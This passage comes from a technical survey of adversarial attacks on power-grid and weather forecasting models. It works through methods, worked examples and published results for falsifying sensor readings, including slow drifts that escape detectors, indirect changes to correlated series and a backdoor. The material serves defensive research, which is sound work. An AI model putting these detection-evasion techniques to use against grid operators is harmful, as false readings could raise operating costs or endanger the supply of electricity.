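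To find the best the attacker can do over a long period, add up the changes to $T$ successive forecasts. Except at the two ends, every false amount appears once with coefficient 1.3 and once with −0.4, so it contributes 0.9 times its size:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_{t+1} = 0.9\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}p_t + 1.3\,p_T - 0.4\,p_0 \;\le\; 90\,T + 80.$$

The average increase is therefore at most $90 + 80/T$ MW, or 90.5 MW over a week of hourly forecasts. Adding 100 MW to every reading is enough to raise every forecast by 90 MW.

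The constraint nearly halves how far an attacker can push demand forecasts up, but it doesn't limit an attacker who doesn't care about the direction of the error. If the false amounts alternate between +100 and −100 MW, the two in each window always have opposite signs, and the forecasts move by +170, −170, +170 MW and so on.

With longer windows, both kinds of attacker may be unable to do maximum damage in every window. Suppose a forecaster has coefficients of −0.3, 0.6 and 0.6, from the oldest reading to the newest. The worst perturbation of a single window gives the two newest readings the same sign. An hour later these are the oldest and middle readings, and the worst perturbation gives them opposite signs. No sequence of false values can therefore do maximum damage in both windows. If all the coefficients are positive, however, adding the same amount to every reading is the worst perturbation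 for every window, so the overlap between windows does not limit the attacker.

### Temporally unified perturbations

Su and colleagues formalised this constraint in February 2026. They call a perturbation temporally unified if it changes the values at each time step $t$ by the same amount $p_t$ in every window containing that step. They also limit the change in each variable $d$ to at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its true value $v_t^d$, so that $|p_t^d| \le \varepsilon\,|v_t^d|$.

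To compute such a perturbation, they add up the gradients from all the windows that contain a time step:

$$g_t = \sum_{i\,:\,t \in \text{window } i} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)}{\partial v_t}.$$

In the two-hour example, an attacker who wants higher forecasts gets +1.3 from the window where a reading is the newer one and −0.4 from the window where it is the older one. The sum is +0.9, so the attacker raises the reading. The full method takes ten steps with momentum, each 1 percent of the true value, and recomputes the sums after every step. Each step needs one gradient per window, so the calculation takes about as long as PGD.

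Adding up gradients doesn't always find the worst permitted attack. If the example forecaster's clean forecasts are all slightly too high, every sum is positive, so the method raises every reading to its limit and stops with forecasts 90 MW higher. Changes with alternating signs would have moved the forecasts by 170 MW. The measured damage is therefore a lower bound on what a temporally unified attack can do.

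Su and colleagues tested the method on four forecasters: FreTS (a plain feed-forward design), SegRNN (recurrent), TimesNet (convolutional) and iTransformer (a transformer). They used three public datasets, a lookback and a horizon of 96 steps each, and a budget of 10 percent. They compared the method with eight existing attacks, which they adapted to use one false value per time step. The table shows the average increase in mean squared error, first when the attacker knows the forecaster's parameters and then when the attacker computes the perturbation on one of the other three models.

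| Data | Known model, best adapted attack | Known model, unified method | Other model, best adapted attack | Other model, unified method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer station | 6.4% | 10.9% | 4.3% | 6.5% |
| Electricity consumption | 8.4% | 25.7% | 4.4% | 8.0% |
| Road traffic | 3.1% | 9.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

These effects are modest. A rise of 10.9 percent in mean squared error is about 5 percent in RMSE, which would turn a typical error of 120 MW into 126 MW. One model, iTransformer, also accounts for much of the electricity average. Its error rose by 55.6 percent, while the errors of the other three rose by 15 to 24 percent. iTransformer was the most accurate of the four on clean data but third under attack.

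The 10 percent limit may be tighter than it sounds. The errors on clean data, between 0.15 and 0.7, are so small that they must refer to rescaled series, in which zero usually stands for the average. If Su and colleagues applied the limit to the rescaled values too, an attacker could hardly change a reading close to its average, however many megawatts it represented.

### Is the comparison fair?

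The unified method beat the older attacks partly because of how Su and colleagues adapted them. An older attack produces up to 96 conflicting values for each reading, and Su and colleagues picked one at random. In the two-hour example, an attacker who wants higher forecasts would compute +100 MW for a reading in one window and −100 MW in the next. Choosing between these at random doesn't raise the forecasts on average, so it's not surprising that several adapted attacks made SegRNN slightly more accurate on the traffic data.

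A fairer adaptation of the older attacks would add up the conflicting gradients before choosing a direction. Su and colleagues come close to testing this. Their method did nearly as much damage to SegRNN on the transformer data with a single step as with more steps, which suggests that most of its advantage comes from adding up the gradients. The older attacks might do almost as well if they did the same. None of the eight comparison attacks is plain random noise, so the tests don't show how much of the damage depends on choosing the values carefully.

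The method also uses information that a live attacker wouldn't have. To choose the false value for one hour, it adds up gradients from windows that end up to 95 hours later, and it compares the forecast from each window with the actual values of the following 96 hours. The attacker would therefore need to know the true series 191 hours ahead, or almost eight days.

The constraint made a large difference in a further test on the traffic data. Without it, FGSM raised TimesNet's mean squared error by 86 percent, about 23 times the 3.8 percent rise from its adapted form. Three attacks designed for forecasting raised it by 104 to 105 percent, and the unified method by 15.5 percent. The test covered only one model, on data from outside the power sector, and a better method might do more within the constraint. But the results suggest that studies which perturb every window separately can greatly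 overstate the damage from falsified measurements over a long run of forecasts. Their figures are more relevant to a single decision, such as one day's unit commitment.

### Attacking a live stream

Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, studied a live attacker who has seen only past data and can change only data that haven't arrived yet. An attacker who waits for more information has fewer values left to change. They trained a network to imitate an attack that had access to the complete input. The network receives only the data so far and outputs the next perturbation. This can work because past values help predict later ones. They tested it on voice commands. Electricity load should be easier to anticipate because it follows daily and weekly cycles.

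Chen and Zhu (2019), in *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, treated the live attack as a control problem. Their attacker changes the underlying system, not just its measurements, and tries to steer the forecasts along a chosen path with little effort. Because the attacker doesn't know future values, it predicts them with a model of the system and uses the predictions to plan several steps ahead. It carries out only the first action, then plans again when the next value arrives.

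Planning ahead helps an attacker because each altered reading affects later forecasts as well as the next one. In the two-hour example, adding 100 MW to one reading raises the next forecast by 130 MW but lowers the one after it by 40 MW.

### Choosing when to attack

A live attacker may also want to change as few readings as possible, since every change takes effort and risks discovery. Su and colleagues describe an earlier method by Wu and co-authors that masks time steps in a window to score their importance, then keeps the perturbation only at the highest-scoring ones. Chao's group used a similar idea to disrupt grid restoration by altering a handful of weather entries.

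Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, combined selective attacks with a live setting. Their forecaster is a CNN that predicts household electricity use one minute ahead. The system keeps only a limited buffer of recent data. The attacker knows the model's parameters and decides at each minute whether to attack, as follows:

1. A second model produces a prediction interval, a range that should contain the next value with a set probability. A calibration step on held-back data widens or narrows the range until it does so about as often as intended.
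2. The attacker compares the width of this interval with the widths of recent intervals.
3. If the width is in roughly the top 10 percent, the attacker perturbs the input with FGSM or one of two iterative methods. Otherwise the attacker leaves it unchanged.

The threshold moves with the recent data, so the attack rate stays about the same when demand becomes more or less volatile. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues tested the method on about two million minutes of data from one household and on data from 25 houses in the Austin area of Texas. They report that RMSE rose by a factor of up to 2.17 on the first dataset and up to 2.42 on the second.

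These figures compare forecasts under INTARG with forecasts under another attack, not with clean forecasts. The other attack ignored the intervals and perturbed a similar share of time steps. The researchers calculated the error only at the minutes under attack and did not give the clean error for those minutes.

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe the minutes INTARG selects for attack as moments of high confidence, but a wide interval means the forecaster is unsure. They also explain that intervals widen in volatile periods, so INTARG attacks when the forecast would probably have been poor anyway.

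The study's own results also suggest this. When the FGSM budget on the household data tripled from 0.05 to 0.15, the error under the comparison attack doubled from 0.117 to 0.237, while the error under INTARG rose only from 0.253 to 0.297. Either INTARG had nearly reached its maximum effect at the smallest budget, or much of the error was there before the attack. The second seems more likely, since the same perturbation method kept getting stronger in the comparison attack. Without the error on clean inputs, the study can't show that choosing the moment makes an attack more damaging.

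INTARG also doesn't enforce the sliding-window constraint. If the attacker leaves the input unchanged whenever the interval is narrow, a reading that was false in one window returns to its true value a minute later. Attacking in volatile periods may still help avoid detection, because unusual inputs are harder to notice when normal inputs are unusual too. In the same FGSM test at a budget of 0.05, a detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell from 0.369 to 0.165.

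### Jagged changes and slow drifts

Load at one hour is usually close to load an hour earlier. This correlation between nearby values, called autocorrelation, makes some false readings easy to spot. If a series has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the correlation between neighbouring values is $\rho$, the hourly changes have a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. With $\sigma$ = 700 MW and $\rho$ = 0.99, that is about 99 MW. An error of 100 MW is small compared with the normal spread of load, but alternately adding and subtracting 100 MW shifts every hourly change by 200 MW, about twice the standard deviation of those changes.

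Attackers can respond by making their perturbations smoother. *Fre-CW* (2025) describes earlier work by Pialla and colleagues that added a smoothness penalty to the basic iterative method. In the examples Su and colleagues plotted, temporally unified perturbations also looked smoother than the alternatives, but the researchers didn't test whether a detector would miss these perturbations.

A slow drift is much harder to detect, especially if the operator checks each reading against an earlier forecast. The forecaster has already used the previous false readings, so it expects the next one. The two-hour example shows how large the difference can be:

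| False amounts added to the readings | Change in the forecasts | Gap the attack adds between a reading and its forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating +100 and −100 MW | ±170 MW | 270 MW |
| Constant +100 MW | +90 MW | 100 MW in the first hour, 10 MW from the third |
| Rising by 5 MW an hour to +100 MW | rising to about +90 MW | never more than 12.5 MW |

The alternating attack causes the largest errors but also the largest gaps. The slow drift eventually raises the forecasts as much as the constant attack does, and its gap of at most 12.5 MW would be too small to notice among ordinary forecast errors of around 120 MW. In this example, an attacker who needs to stay hidden must therefore do much less damage. Jagged noise can stand out in an image too, because neighbouring pixels are also correlated. But a slow rise in load looks like colder weather or growing demand, and the readings alone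 may not show the cause.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) require the attacker to evade a detector but set no fixed perturbation budget. The attacker adds one false signal to the data stream, and the detector compares each new reading with the average of earlier forecasts for that hour. Anand and Pappas show that, with some forecasters, the false signal can keep growing while its effect on the detector stays small, because successive false values cancel out in the part of the network that feeds the detector. The forecast deteriorates once the hidden values become too large or the attack stops. A fixed budget would rule out this attack, so a forecaster that passes a test with a small budget $\varepsilon$ could still be vulnerable to it.

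They also ran experiments on the hourly electricity use of a single large consumer, with 84 hours of input and a 12-hour horizon. The alarm threshold allowed two or three false alarms a year. Even after training the forecaster on attacked data, they found that attacks below the threshold raised its mean absolute error from 46 to 108. This increase depends heavily on the threshold. If the threshold of 400 applies to the 12 hourly errors combined, as in their attack algorithm, the mean absolute error can't exceed $400/\sqrt{12}$, or about 115, without raising an alarm, so the attack came close to the maximum.

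### When forecasts become inputs

Some forecasters predict only one step ahead. To cover a longer horizon, they add each forecast to the input window as if it were a measurement and predict the next step from the updated window. A false reading can then affect later forecasts both directly and through the earlier forecasts it distorted.

Suppose an attacker changes the last two readings of the two-hour example by −100 and +100 MW, and the forecaster predicts the next day in this way. Each forecast error then depends on the previous two errors, with $e_n = 1.3\,e_{n-1} - 0.4\,e_{n-2}$. The first five errors are 170, 181, 167, 145 and 122 MW, and the error falls to about 2 MW after 24 hours.

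If the coefficient were 1.5 instead of 1.3, the error would eventually grow by 15 percent an hour, or about thirtyfold in a day. But such a forecaster would also magnify its ordinary errors, so its developer would probably notice.

Anand and Pappas prove a general version of this result for a simplified, linear form of their forecaster. If the feedback loop magnifies errors, the bound on the damage grows exponentially with the horizon. They also trained simple linear models on a noisy sine wave. The feedback loops in these models multiplied errors by between 0.998 and 1.003 per step, so errors stayed nearly the same size, and attacks did more damage as the horizon got longer. In well-trained forecasters, errors that persist and add up are therefore a more likely problem than exponential growth, which is a risk when the loop magnifies errors substantially.

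Deep networks can also have a feedback loop, which *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* (2026) describes in AI weather models. An error makes the next input less like the training data, the model performs worse on that unfamiliar input, and the larger error makes the following input even less familiar. The study found that predicted weather states moved further from real ones, by a statistical measure of distance, as the number of steps increased. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since errors could accumulate in the same way without the model getting worse at each step. The study examined ordinary errors, but false observations in a model such as GenCast would enter the same kind of loop.

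Feedback also makes attacks harder to compute when the forecaster is probabilistic. Such a model outputs a probability distribution for each step, draws a value from it, and uses that value as the next input. Repeating the whole forecast many times gives a range of possible futures. In *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) found a way to calculate gradients through these random draws and successfully attacked forecasts of electricity consumption with small perturbations.

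Forecasters that predict the whole horizon at once avoid this loop. With a step-by-step forecaster, the operator can limit the damage by forecasting again when new measurements arrive, because they replace the earlier predictions in the window. This only helps if the new measurements are genuine.

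## What changes when the inputs are of different kinds?

An attacker who can edit one pixel of a photograph can usually edit them all, but a forecaster's inputs differ in who can reach them as well as in their units. An outsider who intercepts the weather feed can alter the temperatures, whereas altering the load records usually takes an insider or a break-in at the grid operator. Calendar inputs, such as a flag marking public holidays, are harder still to falsify. Dezvarei, Tomsovic and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Physical-Based Constraints in Short-Term Load Forecasting*, point out that calendar values are widely known, so an operator would notice a false hour or weekday.

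The same problem arises with tabular data, such as medical or financial records. *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (2020) counts an altered record as valid only if it preserves the correlations between features and doesn't alter any feature that nobody could change in real life. Attacks borrowed from image recognition don't guarantee that a record meets either condition.

### Why a single ε misleads

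Researchers often standardise each input by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, then apply one $\varepsilon$ to all of them. Kortmann and Cramer's limit of 0.1 works roughly this way. The table shows what $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would allow for some plausible inputs.

| Input | Standard deviation | Change allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 8 °C | 0.8 °C |
| Load | 900 MW | 90 MW |
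| Wind speed | 4 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| Holiday flag (1 on 3 percent of days) | 0.17 | 0.017 |

A temperature forecast can easily be wrong by 0.8 °C without any attack. A change of 90 MW equals the output of a small power station, and the attacker would have to hide it in the operator's own records. A genuine holiday flag is always 0 or 1, so it can't be 0.017. The only meaningful change is from one value to the other, which is almost six standard deviations and far outside the limit.

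Relative limits have a different problem, which is that they depend on where the scale puts zero. Su and colleagues limited each change to 10 percent of the true value, which is reasonable for quantities with a natural zero, such as load or wind speed. For a temperature of 2 °C, however, this allows a change of only 0.2 °C, and at 0 °C it allows none. If the same 2 °C is recorded as 35.6 °F, the limit becomes 3.56 °F, or almost 2 °C.

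*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) argues that a single norm is too crude for time series and limits both the share of time steps that the attacker may change and the size of each change. It multiplies $\varepsilon$ by the variance of the input to make series of different sizes comparable. But variance has squared units, so the limit still depends on scale. With a standard deviation of 900 MW and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the formula allows changes of 810 MW if the series is in megawatts, but only 0.81 MW if the same series is in gigawatts. The formula gives consistent limits only if the series have already been standardised, and dividing by the standard deviation would have been enough.

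The choice of scale can also affect which inputs an attack selects. In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, the sparse attack applies one $\varepsilon$ to four weather variables and changes the ten entries with the largest gradients. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit would reduce the temperature gradients to 56 percent of their size in Celsius, so some temperature entries could drop out of the top ten even though the forecaster would be just as sensitive to the weather.

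Setting limits in physical units, such as the 4 °F used in the main Swiss tests, avoids these problems and lets a grid operator judge whether anyone would notice the change.

### Limits, masks and ties between inputs

A better description of the attack gives each input $i$ its own limit $\varepsilon_i$, in its own unit, and a mask $m_i$ that is 1 if the attacker can alter the input and 0 if not:

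$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le m_i\,\varepsilon_i \;\text{ for every } i, \qquad g(x+\delta) \le 0.$$

The function $g$ expresses relationships that the altered inputs must still satisfy. Dezvarei and colleagues wrote down an attack on load forecasts in nearly this form, with temperature as the only input the attacker can alter. Three years earlier, Chen and colleagues used the mask and the temperature limit but not $g$.

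The mask depends on the attacker. For someone who intercepts the weather feed, it is 1 for the weather inputs and 0 for everything else, while an insider at the control centre may also be able to change past load. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) notes that setting such constraints takes thorough knowledge of the field. Setting the limits takes the same knowledge. One sensible basis for them is the normal error of each measurement, which Imgrund and colleagues used to scale their changes to weather data.

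Several physical relationships could go into $g$:

- **Neighbouring stations.** Two thermometers 20 kilometres apart rarely differ by much, so an attacker who raises one reading by 3 °C may have to raise the other as well.
- **Temperature and humidity.** The dew point, the temperature at which water vapour starts to condense, can't normally exceed the air temperature. If the feed gives an air temperature of 20 °C and a dew point of 19 °C, an attacker who lowers the temperature by 2 °C must also lower the dew point.
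- **Wind speed and power.** If an attacker raises a measured wind speed, the wind farm's recorded output for that hour should be higher too, provided the turbines are below their rated speed.

False wind measurements have to fit the power output recorded at the same time. Tomorrow's wind forecast has no recorded output to match, so an attacker can alter it without falsifying any output data.

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, put separate limits, masks and correlations into one condition, $\|\Omega\delta\| \le \varepsilon$, where $\Omega$ is a matrix. If $\Omega$ has entries only on its diagonal, each input gets its own limit, and a very large entry works as a mask. To include correlations, they use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change against the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the data:

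$$\sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta} \le \varepsilon.$$

Suppose the temperature readings at two stations each have a standard deviation of 8 °C, and the correlation between them is 0.99. Raising both readings by 2 °C gives a Mahalanobis distance of 0.25. Raising one by 2 °C and lowering the other by 2 °C gives 3.54, which is 14 times as large, although an ordinary $L_2$ norm treats the two changes as equal. The Mahalanobis distance captures only linear relationships, so it suits neighbouring thermometers better than wind speed and turbine output, which have a cubic relationship.

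### Changing a forecast through other series

Masks can also describe an attacker who leaves the target series alone. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, by Liu, Park and colleagues, examines forecasters that predict several series together. If two customers' consumption tends to rise at the same time, such a forecaster may learn to use one customer's past consumption to predict the other's future consumption. An attacker can then change the forecast for customer 1 by altering the records of customer 5. An operator who checks customer 1's meter to investigate the bad forecast will find only correct readings.

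Let $\mathcal{I}$ be the set of target series, $\chi(z)$ the future values that the attacker wants to change, and $t_{\text{adv}}$ the values the attacker wants the forecaster to predict. The attack solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \big\|\mathbb{E}[\chi(z)\,|\,x+\delta] - t_{\text{adv}}\big\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{t,i}|\delta_{t,i}| \le \eta, \qquad s(\delta) \le \kappa, \qquad \delta^{\mathcal{I}} = 0.$$

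The expectation is there because the forecaster returns a probability distribution. The number of altered series, $s(\delta)$, can't exceed $\kappa$, and the last condition prevents any change to the targets.

Finding the best $\kappa$ series would mean comparing a huge number of combinations, so Liu and colleagues use two approximations. The deterministic attack runs PGD on all the series, adds up the absolute changes in each, keeps the $\kappa$ series with the largest totals and resets the rest. The probabilistic attack learns, for each series, the probability of altering it and the mean and spread of a random perturbation. The probabilities add up to at most $\kappa$, so the attack alters no more than $\kappa$ series on average.

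They tested the attacks on DeepVAR, a recurrent network that predicted ten series at once. The data were the hourly consumption of electricity customers, traffic on San Francisco roads, taxi rides in New York and page views on Wikipedia. For electricity, the network read 96 hours of data, and the attacker tried to halve or double the forecast of one customer's consumption 24 hours ahead. They measured error with the weighted quantile loss, which compares the whole forecast distribution with the actual value. The table shows how much the deterministic attack changed this loss.

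| Series altered | Electricity | Traffic | Taxi rides | Page views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20% | −4% | +8% | +48% |
| 3 | +60% | −6% | +35% | +68% |
| 5 | +102% | +21% | +67% | +159% |
| 7 | +134% | +59% | +95% | +214% |

The results for several altered series are more convincing than those for one. On the electricity data, altering one series raised the loss from 0.29 to 0.34, an increase smaller than the reported spread of ±0.17 without an attack and ±0.21 with it. The traffic forecasts improved slightly when the attacker altered one or three series. PGD computes the changes as if the attacker could alter every series, including the target, so the few changes that are kept may work badly on their own, which could explain these results. In a second traffic test, with one target series and a forecast one hour ahead, altering one series raised the loss by 6 percent and altering three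 raised it by 38 percent.

The probabilistic attack did more damage on the electricity data, raising the loss by 50 percent with $\kappa = 1$ and by 214 percent with $\kappa = 5$. However, $\kappa$ limits only the average number of altered series. If each of the nine other series has an even chance of being altered, a quarter of the attacks will change six or more. The published algorithm also does not clip the random changes to $\eta$, so some of the extra damage may come from larger changes.

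These attacks are sparse, but the changes they make can be large. Liu and colleagues capped the change to every series at the same $\eta$, half of the largest past value in any of them. If the largest of the ten customers peaked at 400 kilowatts, the attacker could change the consumption of a customer who normally uses 20 kilowatts by up to 200. A separate limit for each customer would prevent this, but the results don't show how much damage the attacks would still do.

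A further test gives better evidence that the attack exploits the link DeepVAR has learned between series. Liu and colleagues computed a perturbation of customer 5's records on a network that forecasts each series separately, then gave the altered records to DeepVAR. The loss for customer 1 rose from 0.288 to 0.322. When they computed the perturbation on DeepVAR itself, the loss rose to 0.390, an increase three times as large.

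*BadTime* (2025) uses the indirect route in a backdoor attack, in which the attacker corrupts the training data so that the trained forecaster fails whenever a chosen pattern appears in its inputs. It estimates how strongly each variable influences the target and hides the pattern in the most influential ones. The paper argues that people who see a strange forecast first examine the inputs for the variable being forecast. Spreading the pattern over several variables also makes it shorter in each.

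An indirect attack relies on the correlation between series, but it may also break that correlation. Suppose a substation meter records the total consumption of the ten customers. If the attacker adds 200 kilowatts to customer 5's record and changes nothing else, the ten records no longer add up to the total. To hide the mismatch, the attacker must either falsify the substation meter's record too or subtract 200 kilowatts from the other altered customers' records, which could cancel some of the effect on the forecast.

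### Do physical constraints weaken attacks?

Constraints can't make the worst possible attack any stronger, because they only remove options. How much they weaken it depends on the forecaster. Suppose a load forecaster reads temperatures from two neighbouring stations and raises its forecast by 40 MW when both are 1 °C warmer. The attacker can change each temperature by 2 °C, and the two changes may differ by at most 0.5 °C. The 40 MW could come from different pairs of coefficients:

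| Effect of 1 °C at station A | Effect of 1 °C at station B | Worst increase, stations independent | Worst increase, stations tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| +30 MW | +10 MW | 80 MW | 80 MW |
| +60 MW | −20 MW | 160 MW | 90 MW |

The forecaster in the first row responds to warm weather as it should, so the attacker only needs to fake a warmer day at both stations, and the constraint does not reduce the damage. The second forecaster also relies on the difference between the stations, which can happen when a model learns from two nearly identical inputs. The most damaging attack on it uses an implausible pattern across the stations, so the constraint removes almost half of the damage. Constraints between inputs therefore offer most protection where a forecaster has learned a physically odd relationship, and little protection against false weather that is plausible.

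Dezvarei and colleagues proposed a constraint of this kind for Texas. The state's main grid has eight weather zones, and an attacker who falsifies the temperature in some zones but not others may disturb the usual relationship between the zones' load forecasts. The researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of one to the West zone's temperatures and measured how this changed the similarity between the load forecasts for the West and Far West zones.

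The results don't give a usable constraint. One measure of distance between the forecasts rose by 41 percent with the first of two forecasting models but fell by 29 percent with the second. Another changed by less than 0.1 percent with both models. Dezvarei and colleagues acknowledge that the measures vary too much between scenarios to serve as a fixed limit. They also tested no attacker who chooses the false temperatures carefully, so they assume, but don't show, that the constraint would weaken an attack. If one vendor supplies the forecasts for all eight zones, an attacker who controls that feed can change them together.

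*ConAML* (2020) computes attacks on cyber-physical systems whose false measurements must satisfy linear equations and inequalities, such as the sum at a substation. The attacker can't see all the genuine measurements, so the method looks for false values that work with many possible versions of those measurements. *FABLE* notes that earlier attacks on energy forecasts mostly applied FGSM or PGD to the weather inputs and ignored how weather varies in space.

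Arif and colleagues restricted their attack on FourCastNet, an AI model that forecasts global weather, to chosen variables and regions. They also penalised abrupt changes between grid points and values outside a range set for each variable. When they altered only the temperature field, they could still pull the 24-hour forecast towards the weather expected after 120 hours. Without the penalty on abrupt changes, the false data formed a visible patch on the map.

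However, these are penalties, so the attack can exceed a limit if the gain is large enough. There is also no equation relating the variables to one another. Altering temperature alone could even make the data less consistent, because real temperature changes come with changes in pressure, humidity and wind. The experiment shows that an attack can succeed under a mask and a smoothness requirement, but it does not show that the attack would pass a check of the physics.

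The most direct evidence on ties between features comes from classifiers, and it is mixed. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) found that up to 82 percent of PGD examples broke rules learned from network-intrusion and phishing data. Moving each example to the nearest point that obeyed the rules restored 34 percent of a model's accuracy in one domain. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), attacks built to obey such rules caused misclassification rates above 95 percent. An attacker who controlled only five randomly chosen features succeeded about half the time.

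The second result is the better guide to what a skilled attacker could do. Correcting a finished attack shows what an attacker loses by ignoring the rules, but a skilled attacker would account for them from the start. Few published attacks do this. According to *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), only one earlier line of work on tabular data supported relationships between features. It is still an assumption that physical consistency weakens attacks on load, wind and solar forecasters.

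### Defending against the wrong changes

A defence designed for a uniform $\varepsilon$ may protect against the wrong changes. With the standard deviations in the first table, a forecaster trained to withstand $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is trained on temperature errors of 0.8 °C, but the attacker in the main Swiss tests could change temperatures by 2.2 °C. It is also trained on fractional holiday flags, which no attacker would send. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.28 would cover the temperature attack, but the training would also change past load by about 250 MW. The forecaster might then learn to rely less on recent load, one of its most useful inputs, to guard against an attack that an outsider can't carry out.

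Experiments with classifiers suggest that the shape of the permitted changes matters. Erdemir and colleagues trained detectors of malicious PDF files on perturbed examples, varying the shape of the perturbations but keeping their average size the same. They then tested the detectors on real files that an attack had modified without removing the malicious behaviour.

| Training | Accuracy on unmodified files | Modified malicious files detected |
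|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.5% | 11.1% |
| Uniform perturbations | 97.6% | 87.4% |
| Perturbations shaped by the covariance of harmless files | 97.8% | 92.9% |

Training with uniform limits gave most of the protection here, and better-shaped limits added 5.5 percentage points. The gain from better-shaped limits was larger in a test on spam accounts, where detection under an FGSM attack with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ rose from 40 to 81 percent, although FGSM itself uses uniform limits.

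In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on unrealistic adversarial examples protects a model against realistic ones. The results differed across their three tasks. In botnet detection, none of the PGD examples obeyed the rules of network traffic, one of which is that total bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. Training on them still raised accuracy under a realistic attack to 100 percent on all three datasets, from 0 percent on one of them. In classifying film reviews, training on misspelt words raised accuracy under a synonym attack only from 5.5 to 9.3 percent, while training on synonyms raised it to 17.7 percent. For Windows malware, unrealistic examples helped little or not at all.

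Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the directions and sizes of the perturbations. In the botnet data, the realistic and unrealistic attacks changed the inputs in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. In the malware data, the directions differed and the unrealistic changes were much smaller.

The two-station example shows how this could apply to forecasters. When both coefficients are positive, the worst uniform attack and the worst physically consistent attack both raise the two temperatures by 2 °C, so training on one also defends against the other. When the coefficients have opposite signs, the uniform attack changes the temperatures by +2 and −2 °C, while the consistent attack changes them by +2 and +1.5 °C. The cosine similarity between these two attacks is only 0.14, so training on the first may do little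 to defend against the second.

Realistic attacks can take much longer to generate than unrealistic ones. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, they took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long, with the malware attacks the slowest. For a grid forecaster, much of the improvement in realism should take far less computation. Clipping each input to its own limit takes no longer than clipping them all to the same one, and a mask reduces the number of inputs to change. Only enforcing the relations between inputs needs extra computation, and for linear relations, such as a sum of meter readings, this is a standard projection.

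## What can attackers aim for, and how is success measured?

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it makes the label wrong. Forecasts always contain some error, so an attacker must choose how much error to add, in which direction and at what hours. Researchers must then choose how to measure the result, and the same attack can look strong on one measure and weak on another.

### Untargeted, semi-targeted and targeted attacks

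Heinrich and colleagues divide attacks on forecasts into three groups by aim. An untargeted attack makes the error as large as possible, using the objective $\max_{\delta} \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta), y)$ from the first section. The attacker can't control the size of the error, and may produce a forecast so implausible that the operator discards it.

A semi-targeted attack also maximises the error, but keeps the forecast within limits that the attacker has chosen:

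$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_h \le f_h(x+\delta) \le b_h \;\text{ for every hour } h.$$

A semi-targeted attack might keep a false wind forecast between 50 and 75 percent of capacity, so that it looks like an ordinary windy day. Pushing a load forecast as far up or down as possible, as Chen's group did, also counts as semi-targeted. PGD can clip the inputs but not the forecast, so Heinrich's group subtracts a large penalty from the attacker's objective whenever the forecast goes outside the limits.

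A targeted attack brings the forecast as close as possible to a series $y_{\text{adv}}$ that the attacker has written in advance:

$$\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big).$$

Heinrich's group used four such targets for wind power: rising, falling, constant and zigzag. The zigzag isn't realistic, but it tests how freely an attacker can shape the forecast.

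*Targeted Attacks on Timeseries Forecasting* (Govindarajulu, Amballa and colleagues, 2023) classifies the attacker's aims by the feature of the forecast that changes. A directional attack shifts the whole forecast up or down. An amplitude attack caps it at a threshold, which could hide a peak in demand. A temporal attack does either of these only within a chosen period. All three are targeted attacks in Heinrich's sense, because the attacker first chooses the desired series and then minimises the forecast's distance from it.

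FGSM suits some of these aims poorly because it takes a single full step, which can overshoot a target. In the two-hour example forecaster, a step of 100 MW on each reading moves the forecast by 170 MW, even when the target is only 50 MW away. When Govindarajulu's group tried to cap a forecast of household electricity use, PGD came close to the threshold but FGSM missed it.

Govindarajulu and colleagues also argue that targeted attacks are harder to detect. They compared the distributions of forecast errors with and without an attack, using a statistic that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. On the household data with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, untargeted PGD scored 1.0, an upward shift scored 0.70, and a cap within a limited period scored 0.036. But the last attack leaves most of the forecast unchanged, so most of the errors will look normal. An operator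 who checks the evening peaks separately might still notice it.

### Attacks that maximise cost

An attacker who wants to hurt the operator cares about the bill or the blackout, and the forecast error is only a means to it. Such an attack can be written as

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; K\big(u^*(f(x+\delta)),\,y\big),$$

where $u^*(\hat{y})$ is the generator schedule that the operator chooses for the forecast $\hat{y}$, and $K$ is the cost of running that schedule when the actual load is $y$, including a penalty for any customers who lose power. Xu and Teng (2023), in *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting*, mention an earlier attack designed to maximise operating cost.

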